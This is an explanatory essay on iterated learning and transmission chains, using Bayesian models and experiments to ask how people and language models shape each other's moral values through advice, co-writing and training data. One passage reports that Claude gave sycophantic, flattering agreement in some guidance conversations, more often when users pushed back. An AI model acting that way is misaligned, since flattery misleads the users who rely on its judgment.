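# Iterated learning and transmission chains as models of how people and AI shape each other's values

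## Transmission chains and the loop between people and language models

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each one learns from what the previous one produced. Psychologists and linguists use these chains to study how stories, words and customs change as they pass from person to person. The wider process of learning from someone who learned in the same way is called iterated learning. Some of the learners are now large language models. A model learns from text that people wrote, people take advice from the model, and some of what they write afterwards becomes training text for later models.

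Suppose someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. The seller asks a chatbot what to do, comes to agree with its answer, and writes a post about what people owe their relatives in such a deal. A year later, a developer trains a new model on billions of pages, including that post, and another seller facing the same choice asks the new model.

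Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how advice affects opinions, using the laptop dilemma among others. In one experiment, 490 people in Britain marked what the person in a dilemma should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. They then read four sentences of advice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written, and answered again. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average. That figure counts movement in either direction, so some of it may come from people answering a little differently the second time. But in an earlier experiment with 189 people, those who read selfish advice ended about 13 points nearer the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the experimenters credited the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable difference.

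If the loop runs many times, shared values might end up where people's own inclinations lead, where the models' inclinations lead, or somewhere neither would have reached alone. The size of a single shift does not determine the outcome, because small shifts can cancel out or add up over a long chain.

### From retold stories to invented languages

The experimental study of such chains began in Cambridge. In *Experiments on Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett (1932) described a method he called serial reproduction. One participant read a story, such as a Native American folk tale, and wrote it down from memory. Each later participant did the same with the previous participant's version. Details dropped out. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a documentation page for the experiment software Dallinger, the retellings also took on features of the tellers' own culture.

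*Bartlett revisited*, a later study using word lists, shows the pattern more clearly. It compared one person recalling a list several times with a chain of people each recalling the previous person's version. The researchers counted the words that had been on the list, and also "critical" words, which were associated with the list but never on it. Both counts held steady when one person did all the recalling. Along the chain, the number of list words fell but the number of critical words did not, so words people expected to find made up a growing share of what they passed on.

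Starting in the late 1990s, the linguist Simon Kirby applied the idea to language. A child works out a grammar from a limited number of sentences, then produces sentences that someone else learns from. Kirby simulated chains of such learners on a computer, and he and his colleagues later ran them with people, each of whom learned a small made-up language and reproduced it for the next participant. Features that are easy to learn tend to spread, but speakers also need a language that lets them tell things apart, and natural languages reflect both pressures. A moral maxim could likewise last because it is easy to learn or because people find it useful to repeat, and its survival alone would not be enough to tell which.

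### Prior, posterior and bottleneck

Kirby's successors rewrote these chains in the language of probability. A learner's prior is what it favours before seeing any data, written as probabilities over the possible conclusions. The posterior is the same set of probabilities after the data have come in. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other: multiply the prior probability of each conclusion by the probability of the data if that conclusion were true, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. In symbols, for a conclusion *h* and data *d*,

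P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over every conclusion h′ that the learner considers.

A newcomer wants to know whether this is a "promise town", where 90% of residents would tell the laptop seller to keep the promise, or a "price town", where only 30% would. The newcomer starts with a prior of 0.4 for the promise town and 0.6 for the price town. One resident, asked about the laptop, answers "keep the promise". Multiplying each prior by the probability of that answer gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the promise town and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the price town. These sum to 0.54, so the posterior for the promise town is 0.36 / 0.54, or about 0.67. A second resident who gives the same answer would raise it to about 0.86.

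A learner's prior strength is the amount of data it takes to move the learner away from its prior, counted as a number of imagined earlier observations. In *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, a learner estimates how common one of two variants is by adding the sightings of each variant to a starting count. If eight residents out of ten favour keeping the promise, a learner who began with one imagined observation on each side will estimate the town's share at 9/12, or 75%. A learner who began with fifty on each side will estimate it at 58/110, or 53%, barely above its starting estimate of 50%.

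In the tutorial's simulations, each learner hears only ten utterances from the previous one. This limit on the data passed between learners is called the bottleneck. A small sample can misrepresent its source. If a town is evenly split on a question, ten residents chosen at random will divide five and five only about a quarter of the time. Learners rely on their prior inclinations to settle whatever the data leave open, so the narrower the bottleneck, the more those inclinations influence each handover and the less time the original survives.

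The town example becomes a chain if each newcomer settles on one of the two conclusions, choosing each with its posterior probability, and then gives the next newcomer a single verdict of the kind that a resident of the chosen town would give. If the first person in the chain believes in the promise town, the second will believe in it with probability 0.61. If the first believes in the price town, that probability is 0.26. After five links the probability is about 0.40 in both cases, and it stays there. Individual chains keep switching between the two beliefs, but the probability of each belief no longer depends on what the first person believed. These long-run probabilities are the chain's stationary distribution. They match the newcomers' prior, as Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved they must in chains of identical learners like these.

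### What a chain of values passes on

Values are harder to score than word lists, because a person can hold the same value, or seem to, in the form of a verdict on a case, a weighting of considerations or a stated principle.

A verdict is a judgement about what somebody should do in one situation. The slider that Landes and colleagues used measures verdicts well because respondents rate the same case on the same scale before and after. The wording needs care, especially when the respondent is a model. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports on experiments in which language models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and leaned towards "no" over "yes" even when the two versions of a question were logically equivalent. A model might answer "no" both to "should the seller keep the promise?" and to "should the seller break it?" Asking both questions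 exposes this habit of answering "no", which a chain built on only one of them would record as a moral view.

A weighting is how much one consideration counts against another, here a promise against a hundred dollars. An experimenter could measure it by raising the online offer step by step and noting the price at which the respondent stops favoring the uncle. Considerations can also be identified from ordinary conversation. *Values in the Wild* (2025) did this for hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy". This method covers what a model does in use, but how often a consideration appears doesn't show how much weight it has, since a model may mention the uncle's feelings in every response and still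 recommend the $300 every time.

A principle is a general sentence that a person or model will endorse, such as "keep your promises even when it costs you". Surveys measure agreement with such sentences, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. A well-known weakness of this method is that people endorse principles they do not follow in their verdicts.

A verdict can pass down a chain without the principle behind it. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, found that people accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily with an argument than without one, and the same held for advice they believed came from a human. In the last experiment by Landes and colleagues, good reasons likewise added nothing to the effect of a bare recommendation, although patently absurd reasons may have weakened it. Someone who receives only the verdict has to guess at the principle, and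 the guess will depend partly on their prior. A chain could therefore preserve its verdicts for some time while the reasons for them drift, and an experiment that records only slider responses would not detect the drift.

### How people and models learn from each other

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) named the general phenomenon, which they define as "culture mediated or generated by machines". They argue that intelligent machines alter all three of the processes by which culture evolves, which are variation (which ideas exist), transmission (how ideas pass between individuals) and selection (which ideas people take up). Language models recombine ideas (variation), act as teachers (transmission) and give answers that people choose between (selection). The paper is a perspective piece and its forecasts are conjectures, but one bears directly on values. Brinkmann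 and colleagues suggest that where human and machine biases differ, machines might preserve cultural traits that people alone would lose, but that the same difference could also cause more to be lost in each transmission between people and machines.

Advice is the most visible way people learn from models. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an idea of what such users ask. In about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations with Claude, each from a different user, the user asked what to do in their personal life. Ethics was one of nine categories of these questions, but 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money, so few people seem to bring Claude a question they would call moral. Many of the other questions will still have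 a moral side. The transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

People who consult chatbots also have other advisers. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more religious among them sought moral advice from chatbots more often, mainly because they sought it more often from every source. Such people hear the model's opinion alongside those of family and friends, so a real transmission chain is much more complicated than one in which each learner has a single teacher.

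Co-writing with a language model influences people less noticeably. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about a public question while an AI assistant with a built-in slant offered to finish their sentences. The attitudes they reported afterwards had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In co-writing, people learn from the model while producing new text with it, so the text already carries the model's slant, whatever the writer later believes.

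People also read text that models wrote, often without knowing it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had generated or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked ones.

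In the other direction, models learn from people by two routes, which differ in how long the effect lasts. In-context learning is a model's use of what is in its prompt, with its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Its effect ends with the conversation unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude contain a probable example. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised more than the facts warranted, in 18% of the guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. This is only a correlation, and an automatic classifier did the scoring, but we would expect such a difference if users' objections were shifting the model's judgments within the conversation.

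Retraining changes the weights with new data, and so can change the model's prior for every later user. Some of that data is web text, which Visokay and colleagues point out is the largest source of training text, so earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. Human ratings also shape later models. People compare a model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they prefer, which Brinkmann and colleagues liken to a teacher choosing among a student's solutions. Developers also choose what later models learn from users. Anthropic's researchers built artificial training conversations from the ways users had pressed Claude for agreement, and used them to teach later models to resist that pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor in relationship advice, though Anthropic notes that much else had changed between the two.

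A language model's prior is largely a product of human text, which complicates the contrast between people's inclinations and the models'. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes culture as a kind of shared prior that individual minds inherit and update. A model trained on the written record inherits a version of it too, but that version may not be faithful, because some people write far more than others and developers filter and retrain. This process can introduce a leaning towards "no". The model's prior also does not stay fixed. In the town example, the newcomers all arrive with the same 0.4, however long the chain runs, whereas a model retrained on what the townspeople have since written may start with a different number each time.

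## A chain of identical learners: Griffiths and Kalish's theorem

In the town example, the newcomers' long-run beliefs match their prior. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005), Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of conclusions and almost any kind of data, provided that the learners share one prior and are sampling learners. A sampling learner picks each conclusion with probability equal to that conclusion's posterior, so it adopts a conclusion with a posterior of 0.67 about two times out of three. Their longer paper, *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (2007), covers whole populations and maximising learners, which always pick the most probable conclusion. Both papers are about language, but the proof does not depend on that, so a conclusion can be a grammar or the view that a promise to an uncle outweighs a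 hundred dollars.

### The proof

Like the newcomers, each learner receives data *d* from the previous one, samples a conclusion and produces data for the next. The probability that a learner picks conclusion *i* when the previous learner held conclusion *j* is therefore

Q(i | j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j),

where the sum runs over all the data that the previous learner could have produced. This probability depends only on the previous learner's conclusion, and it is the same at every link. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain.

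One more link leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. To check that the prior has this property, suppose that the previous learner holds each conclusion *j* with its prior probability P(j), and work out the probabilities for the next learner:

Σ_j Q(i | j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) Σ_j P(d | j) P(j)

= Σ_d P(i | d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d | i) P(i)

= P(i).

The second line holds because averaging the probability of the data over the prior gives P(d), the probability a learner assigns to the data before seeing them. The third line is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). In the last step, the probabilities of all possible data under conclusion *i* add up to one and drop out. So the next learner also holds each conclusion with its prior probability.

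We can also see this without algebra. A learner with a prior of 0.7 for some conclusion will sometimes receive data that raise this probability and sometimes data that lower it. If each kind of data arrives as often as the learner expects, the changes cancel out and the average posterior is still 0.7. This condition holds when the previous learner's conclusions are distributed according to the prior. The original data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every link.

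For the chain to reach the prior from any starting point, learners must also be able to get from every conclusion to every other in some number of links, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. The first condition fails if people who hold one value never give a verdict that people who hold the rival value might give. The next learner can then infer the value from a single verdict, and every later learner will hold whatever value the first one held. Griffiths and Kalish call such a conclusion a sink. A small rate of error, or some cases on which the two values agree, is enough to remove it.

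Statisticians already used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw examples from a probability distribution over several unknown quantities when drawing them all at once is too hard. The program holds every quantity but one fixed, draws that one from its probabilities given the others, then moves on to the next, cycling through them repeatedly. With two quantities, a conclusion and some data, the program would alternate between drawing a conclusion given the data and drawing data given the conclusion, as successive learners do. Known results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to the learners, including the result that the distance from the final distribution shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each link. The connection also gave psychologists a new experimental method. They can run a chain of people to find out what their prior looks like, just as statisticians run the sampler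 to find out what a distribution looks like.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that affects how easily a learner reaches a conclusion, including memory limits and what the learner has already picked up in other domains. So if a chain of people converged on some value, that would not show the value was innate.

### Two values and one verdict

Let value A be the view that the promise to the uncle outweighs the extra hundred dollars, and value B the view that it does not. Every learner gives A a prior of 0.7 and passes on a single verdict, which matches the learner's own value 80% of the time. After hearing a verdict for A, a learner compares 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so its posterior for A is 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.90. After hearing a verdict for B, it compares 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so its posterior for A is 0.14 / 0.38, or 0.37.

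If the chain starts with someone who holds B, that person gives a verdict for A with probability 0.2 and for B with probability 0.8, so the first learner adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.48. A learner whose teacher holds A adopts it with probability 0.80, by the same sum with the weights reversed. The second learner therefore holds A with probability 0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.63. The probability is 0.68 for the third learner and settles at 0.70 after a few more. Each link removes about two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.70. A chain that starts with someone who holds A also settles at 0.70, after passing through 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71.

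In the long run, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the verdicts favour A. An observer who recorded only the verdicts and took them at face value would underestimate how many people held A.

Now widen the bottleneck, so that each learner hears several verdicts from the previous one. The same formula gives these figures for a chain that starts at B:

| Verdicts passed on at each link | Probability of A after one learner | Learners needed to reach 0.68 | Final probability of A |
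|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.70 |

With ten verdicts at each link, the tenth learner still has only a 30% chance of holding A, and anyone who stopped watching there would probably conclude that people were passing B on faithfully. Griffiths and Kalish saw a similar pattern when they simulated learners choosing among 260 miniature languages. With ten examples at each link instead of one, some languages lasted for hundreds of generations, but over a long enough run each language still appeared as often as its prior probability implied.

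Values that come in degrees, such as a position on the slider that Landes and colleagues used, follow a simpler formula. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) derived it in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information Transmitted* for data that scatter around a true value in a bell curve. Put in terms of prior strength, their result is that if each learner receives *m* observations and has a prior with the weight of *k* observations, each link multiplies the distance between the data's expected average and the prior's average by m / (m + k). Suppose the prior averages 50 on the slider and has the weight of ten observations, and the first learner hears answers that average 80. If each learner passes on ten answers, the expected averages for the next three links are 65, 57.5 and about 54. With forty answers, they are about 74, 69 and 65, which also approach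 50 but more slowly.

### Learners who always pick the likelier value

We now return to one verdict per link and replace the sampling learners with maximising ones. A learner who hears a verdict for A has a posterior of 0.90 for A and adopts it. A learner who hears a verdict for B has a posterior of 0.37 for A and adopts B, so these learners copy whatever they hear. Since a verdict misrepresents its giver's value 20% of the time in either direction, the chain switches from A to B as readily as from B to A, and the long-run probability of A is 50%, unaffected by the prior of 0.7.

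If the prior for A is raised to 0.85, a learner who hears a verdict for B compares 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 with 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and still adopts A. Every learner then holds A, whichever verdict they hear. The switch comes at a prior of 0.8, so raising the prior from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the long-run outcome from an even split to unanimity.

The width of the bottleneck also changes where maximising learners end up. Suppose they have a prior of 0.7 for A and hear two verdicts each. They adopt B only if both verdicts favour B, because after a split they choose A, which has the higher prior. Someone who holds A gives two verdicts for B with probability 0.04, while someone who holds B gives at least one for A with probability 0.36. In the long run A has a probability of 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%. The result is the same with a prior of 0.51, since any preference for A is enough to break a tie. With three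 verdicts there are no ties, and for both of these priors the figure drops back to 50%.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths showed how far such exaggeration can go in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a 2006 conference paper followed by a 2007 journal article of the same title. Their miniature languages had four meanings, each of which took one of four classes of expression. A language was completely regular if all four meanings took the same class. The learners preferred regularity only weakly, giving a completely regular language 1.7 times the prior probability of a completely irregular one. Only four of the 256 possible languages were completely regular, and their combined prior probability was 2.3%. In a chain of maximising learners, these four languages had a combined long-run probability of 58% when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six examples and 84% with three.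 These figures often depended only on how the learners ranked the languages, not on how strongly they preferred one to another.

Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings more common than others and found that exceptions to the regular pattern survived mainly among the common ones. Similarly, the ten most frequent English verbs all have irregular past tenses. Exceptions to a moral rule might also last longest in common situations, such as telling white lies about a present. In rare situations, people would have few examples of an exception to learn from, so they would apply the general rule.

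It is therefore risky to infer a strong inclination from a widespread value. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a later review, makes this point about language, suggesting that weak biases may be enough to explain features that nearly every language has. If people were maximising learners, a value that nearly everyone holds could result from a preference too slight for a survey to detect.

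Whether people sample or maximise is an empirical question. Griffiths and Kalish support sampling by citing a well-established habit called probability matching. When one option wins 70% of the time, people tend to choose it about 70% of the time, although they would win more by always choosing it. Maximising is arguably the more rational strategy, because it gives a learner the best chance of identifying the teacher's conclusion. It is also closer to how engineers usually think of training a neural network, as a search for the single best setting of the weights.

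### Tests with people

Testing the theorem on people requires a task for which their prior is already fairly well known. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky's *Iterated learning* (2007) used one in which participants saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar to go with it. A third bar then showed the correct height, so participants could gradually learn the rule linking width to height. Earlier research had found that people expect a rising straight line, with wider bars going with taller ones, and that they learn this rule fastest.

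The 288 participants, all psychology students in Louisiana, formed 32 "families" of nine people each. The first member of a family trained on 50 pairs of bars and then answered 50 test questions without feedback. Those answers became the training pairs for the second member, who did not know their source, and so on down the family. Eight families began with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 families were producing a rising line, and most had begun to do so after only a few people.

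The other four were producing a falling line. Three of them were among the eight families that had started with a falling line, and only one was among the remaining 24, so the starting point probably still had some effect after nine people. The experiment also doesn't show whether people sample or maximise. The results could have come from learners who sampled and had a strong preference for rising lines, or from learners who maximised and had a mild one. Kalish and colleagues knew the general shape of people's bias beforehand, but they would have needed to know its strength to tell these explanations apart.

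Griffiths and colleagues (2013) used a similar task to test the prediction about bottlenecks. They recruited 135 people in Australia and Louisiana and started every family on a falling line. Each person trained on four pairs of bars in one condition, the same four pairs ten times each in another, and forty different pairs in a third. Each condition had five families, and a family ended when someone produced a clear rising line or after eleven people.

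With four training pairs, all five families switched to a rising line, after ten, five, one, six and three people. With forty training trials, only two of five families switched, whether the trials repeated four pairs or used forty different ones. The other three in each condition were still producing a falling line after eleven people. Repeating four pairs therefore preserved the falling line about as well as using forty different ones, though with five families per condition the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Because the experimenters stopped each family at its first rising line, the results show how quickly the lines changed, but not where a longer chain would have settled.

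A family would keep the falling line for several people, and then one person would flip it to a rising line in a single step. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people's prior has separate peaks at the two kinds of line, with little in between. If moral views have a similar structure, a chain could look stable for a long time and then change at a single link, whereas the slider formula above predicts a steady slide.

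### More than one teacher

The theorem also covers a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one person picked at random. Griffiths and Kalish showed that 0.70 then becomes the share of people who hold A. (Learners with different priors require different mathematics.) Most people, however, learn their values from several others.

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, calculated what happens when learners hear several speakers. Two languages compete in an infinite population of sampling learners, who give the first language a prior of 0.6. Each learner hears three utterances, and 95% of utterances fit the speaker's language. If all three come from one speaker, the first language settles at 60% of the population, as the theorem predicts. If each comes from a different speaker, one language takes over almost completely, and which one depends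 on how many people speak each at first. From an even start, the first language reaches 98%. If fewer than about 45% of people speak it at first, the second language takes over, even though every learner's prior favours the first.

This happens because learners assume that everything they hear comes from a single language. Suppose two utterances fit the first language and one fits the second. The learner must then treat the odd utterance as a slip, and slips are rare, so the evidence favours the first language by 19 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. Learners therefore adopt the majority language more often than its share of speakers would warrant, and the next generation hears an even more one-sided sample. More data now strengthens the effect. When learners give one language a prior of only 0.51 and the population starts evenly split, that language ends up with 55% of speakers if each learner hears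 two utterances, and 98% if each hears three.

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found that two learners per generation are enough to stop a chain from converging to the prior. They pooled the output of two sampling learners and gave it to the next pair. In their view, convergence to the prior requires learners who know all the possible sources of their data, apply Bayes' rule perfectly and then sample, so convergence is "rather the exception than the rule".

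That seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion, because it depends on learners assuming that they are hearing one speaker when they are hearing several different ones. Smith accepts that more sophisticated learners, who realise that their teachers may differ, might restore the original result. For values, the outcome depends on how people interpret disagreement. People who think that a moral question has one right answer, and that most people get it right, will treat a dissenting adviser as mistaken, and so reason like the learners in Smith's model. A value's early lead should matter more in a community of such people than in one where people think their advisers simply care about different things.

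### Evidence from outside the chain

In the examples so far, learners get all their evidence from other learners. Perfors and Navarro questioned this in a 2011 conference paper, *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, and in a 2014 journal version that softened the title to "can be shaped". People can also see for themselves the things they talk about. The original proof lets learners see objects but assumes that seeing an object tells a learner nothing about the language until someone names it. Perfors and Navarro dropped this assumption. For example, if the animals in a region fall into two obvious kinds, a learner might expect the local language to have a word for each before hearing either word.

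With this change, the chain no longer settles at the prior. The long-run probability of a language *h* becomes approximately

Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x),

where *x* stands for the things a learner comes across and Q(x) for how often the world presents them. This is the average of what learners would believe after looking at the world and before anyone had spoken to them. The approximation requires that each learner sees a representative sample of the world. If the learners see nothing at all, the formula gives back the prior.

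Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and in shade from black to white. One group saw squares whose sizes fell into two clusters with a gap between them, a second saw squares with a similar gap in shade, and a third saw squares that varied evenly in both. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, starting from 36 random words. The final words mainly separated small squares from large ones when the gap was in size, and dark from light when it was in shade. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, these words scored about 0.7 against the grouping defined by the gap and under 0.1 against the other one. The words in the third condition matched neither grouping. There were only two chains per condition, but the contrast is large and appears in both chains of each gap condition.

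Outside evidence also has a strong effect in the two-value example. Suppose each sampling learner hears one verdict from its predecessor and makes one observation of its own, which points to B 80% of the time. If learners give this observation the same weight as a verdict, the long-run probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.50. With three such observations each, it falls to 0.23. The prior and the bottleneck between learners stay the same throughout.

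It is hard to say what these observations would be for a value. Kalish and colleagues group cultural norms with languages as things that people can learn only from other people, which would leave no outside evidence. The closest counterpart to the squares is the range of cases people face in life. People who mostly face choices between family and money will need principles that divide up those cases, and they face them whatever their teachers have told them. But the squares only influenced where the boundaries between words fell. Similarly, people could learn from the cases they face which distinctions are worth drawing without learning which side is right.

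Consequences come closer to that. A seller who breaks a promise to an uncle will find out how the uncle reacts. This can correct a mistaken belief, such as that relatives don't mind about money, and so change the verdict. It cannot show how much the uncle's disappointment ought to count, and a learner who gives it no weight will see the same reaction and keep the same value. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, might say that these facts are the outside world. For the facts to affect a chain, learners would need observations that differ depending on which value is correct, and realists disagree about whether any exist.

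Feelings are another candidate. Many people feel a pang at the thought of letting the uncle down, whatever advice they have had. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that research on moral development tends to recognise nature and nurture as sources of information but overlook a third, culture. In a transmission chain, culture is the data that one learner passes to the next. A feeling that comes from nature and is shared by every learner is part of the prior. Only a feeling from a person's own experience could count as fresh evidence, and it would pull a chain in a consistent direction only if most people had similar experiences.

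A fixed text can have the same mathematical effect without being evidence of anything. If every generation reads the same scripture or constitution alongside what its elders say, each learner receives data that the chain has not altered, and the long-run outcome shifts towards the text. Text that people wrote before chatbots existed could have this effect on language models if developers kept including it in the training data. It would keep later models closer to its writers' values, whether or not those values were good.

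## A chain of different learners and the alternating human–AI case

Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. But people differ in their inclinations, and a language model may differ from all of them. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, showed that a mixed chain need not settle at the average of its learners' priors. In their simulations, the learners whose views were hardest to change had influence out of proportion to their number.

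### Weak and strong priors in one chain

The first simulation concerns a grammatical rule that speakers follow in some sentences and break in others. Each learner hears ten sentences from the previous learner, estimates how often speakers follow the rule, and produces ten sentences for the next. The sentences could instead be verdicts on whether to keep a promise, some for keeping it and some for breaking it.

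Half of the learners lean slightly towards the rule. They have a Beta(2,1) prior, which means they start as if they had already heard two sentences that follow the rule and one that breaks it. They therefore expect 67% of sentences to follow it, and their prior strength is 3. The other half lean heavily against the rule. They have a Beta(1,10) prior, as if they had heard one sentence that follows the rule and ten that break it, so they expect 9% of sentences to follow it, and their prior strength is 11.

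Chains with only one kind of learner behaved as the theorem predicts, settling at 67% for weakly inclined learners and 9% for strongly inclined ones. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors. In the mixed chain, the weakly inclined learners followed the rule 36% of the time, 31 points less than among their own kind. The strongly inclined learners followed it 17.5% of the time, only about 8 points more than among their own kind.

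### Calculating the average

These figures don't require a simulation. Let *m* be the share of sentences in which a learner expects the rule before hearing anything, *s* its prior strength and *n* the number of sentences it hears. If *x* of those sentences follow the rule, the learner adds them to its imagined ones, and its new estimate is

(ms + x) / (s + n).

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used a version of this rule to model how people learn two competing names for an object. It can also be written as

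(1 − w)m + w(x / n), where w = n / (n + s).

Here *w* is the weight the learner gives to what it heard, the same fraction that multiplied the distances in the slider example. A sampling learner's output scatters around its estimate, but the scatter averages out over many chains, so the formula gives the exact average output.

With ten sentences, *w* is 10/13, or 0.769, for the weakly inclined learners and 10/21, or 0.476, for the strongly inclined ones. Let *M* be the long-run average for the whole chain. On average, the two kinds of learner then produce

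weak: 0.231 × 0.667 + 0.769M = 0.154 + 0.769M

strong: 0.524 × 0.091 + 0.476M = 0.048 + 0.476M.

Each kind makes up half of the chain, so *M* must equal the average of the two lines, which is 0.101 + 0.623*M*. Solving this gives *M* = 0.27, and substituting that into the two lines gives 0.36 and 0.175, as in the simulation.

This assumes that the kind of learner that comes next is chosen at random, as in the replication code *Model 16* provides. If the two kinds strictly alternated, the average would be 25%. Alternation favours the strongly inclined learners slightly more, because a weakly inclined learner then never learns from another of its own kind.

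When the order is random, the long-run average is a weighted average of the learners' priors, and each learner counts in proportion to 1 − w, or s / (n + s). In this chain, a strongly inclined learner counts about 2.3 times as much as a weakly inclined one. The "extremists" of the title therefore win because they hold their views firmly, not because their views are unusual. If both kinds of learner had a prior strength of 3, they would count equally and the chain would settle at 38%.

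In a chain of identical sampling learners, a wider bottleneck only delays convergence to the prior, but in a mixed chain it also changes the long-run average. With one sentence per link, the two kinds of learner have almost equal influence and the average is 35%. With ten sentences it is 27%, and with a very large number it approaches 21%, where each learner's influence is proportional to the strength of its prior. Navarro and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of judgements on a continuous scale. The more information the learners exchanged, the closer the two groups came to each other, and the group with weaker priors moved much more than the other, accounting for nearly all of the change.

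### A five per cent minority

The effect can be much larger. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had a neutral Beta(1,1) prior and 5% had a Beta(100,1) prior, which strongly favours the rule. These priors average 52%, yet the chain ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time.

Navarro and colleagues don't state how many sentences each learner heard in this case. The formula gives 78% for a hundred sentences, which fits their result and the scale of their graph, but only 61% for the ten sentences used in the earlier simulation. Under the formula, the minority's influence also builds up slowly. If the chain starts at 50% and each learner hears a hundred sentences, the average after twenty learners is still only about 67%.

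They also compared the result with an average of the priors weighted by strength, found that the chain fell slightly short of it, and concluded that the end point of a mixed chain is "not obviously predictable". That may be right for the full distribution of outcomes, but the average outcome is predictable. It falls short of the weighted average of the priors because learners' influence is fully proportional to the strength of their priors only when the bottleneck is very wide.

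When the same population consisted of maximising learners, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth learner. A maximising learner with no leaning picks the share that best fits what it heard, so if it hears the rule in 60 sentences out of 100, it settles on 60% and doesn't pull the chain back towards the middle. Only the 5% with a leaning pull the chain consistently in one direction, so given enough time their leaning decides the outcome.

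A stubborn minority does not always shift the average, because another minority may pull the other way. Navarro and colleagues also simulated six populations in which every learner had a slightly different prior. In five of them, the average belief in the chain stayed at or very near the average of the priors. It moved substantially only when the extreme views lay mostly on one side and the learners who held them were the most confident. Navarro and colleagues suggest that Ferdinand and Zuidema saw no such distortion in their mixed chains because their learners all had equally strong priors. But in all six populations, the chain narrowed the range of beliefs. When everyone was equally confident, the standard deviation fell from 2 to 0.6.

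Mixing different learners can also change one of their tendencies while barely affecting another. In one simulation, learners divided eight items along a line into two categories, each working from four items that the previous learner had labelled. Some learners generalised broadly from an example and others narrowly. Mixing them barely changed how well the categories kept neighbouring items together, but it almost erased a difference in how evenly the learners divided the items. All of them now produced similarly lopsided categories. A chain that preserves people's differences over promises could therefore still reduce their differences over the importance of money, for example, and a study that measured only their views on promises would miss this.

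### Jurors who count the same evidence twice

In the simulations so far, learners differ in their priors, but they can also differ in how much they trust one another. Navarro and colleagues imagine twelve jurors who have sat through the same trial and take a straw poll by passing round a notepad. Each juror writes down a vote, tears off the sheet and passes on the pad, but the paper is so thin that the next juror can read the imprint.

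Some jurors, the "goats", ignore the imprint and vote for the plaintiff with probability 0.4. Others, the "sheep", start with a probability of 0.6 that the plaintiff should win and assume that the previous juror is right nine times out of ten. After reading a vote for the plaintiff, a sheep compares 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so its posterior for the plaintiff is 0.93. After reading a vote for the defendant, it compares 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so its posterior for the plaintiff is 0.14. It then votes for the plaintiff with that posterior probability.

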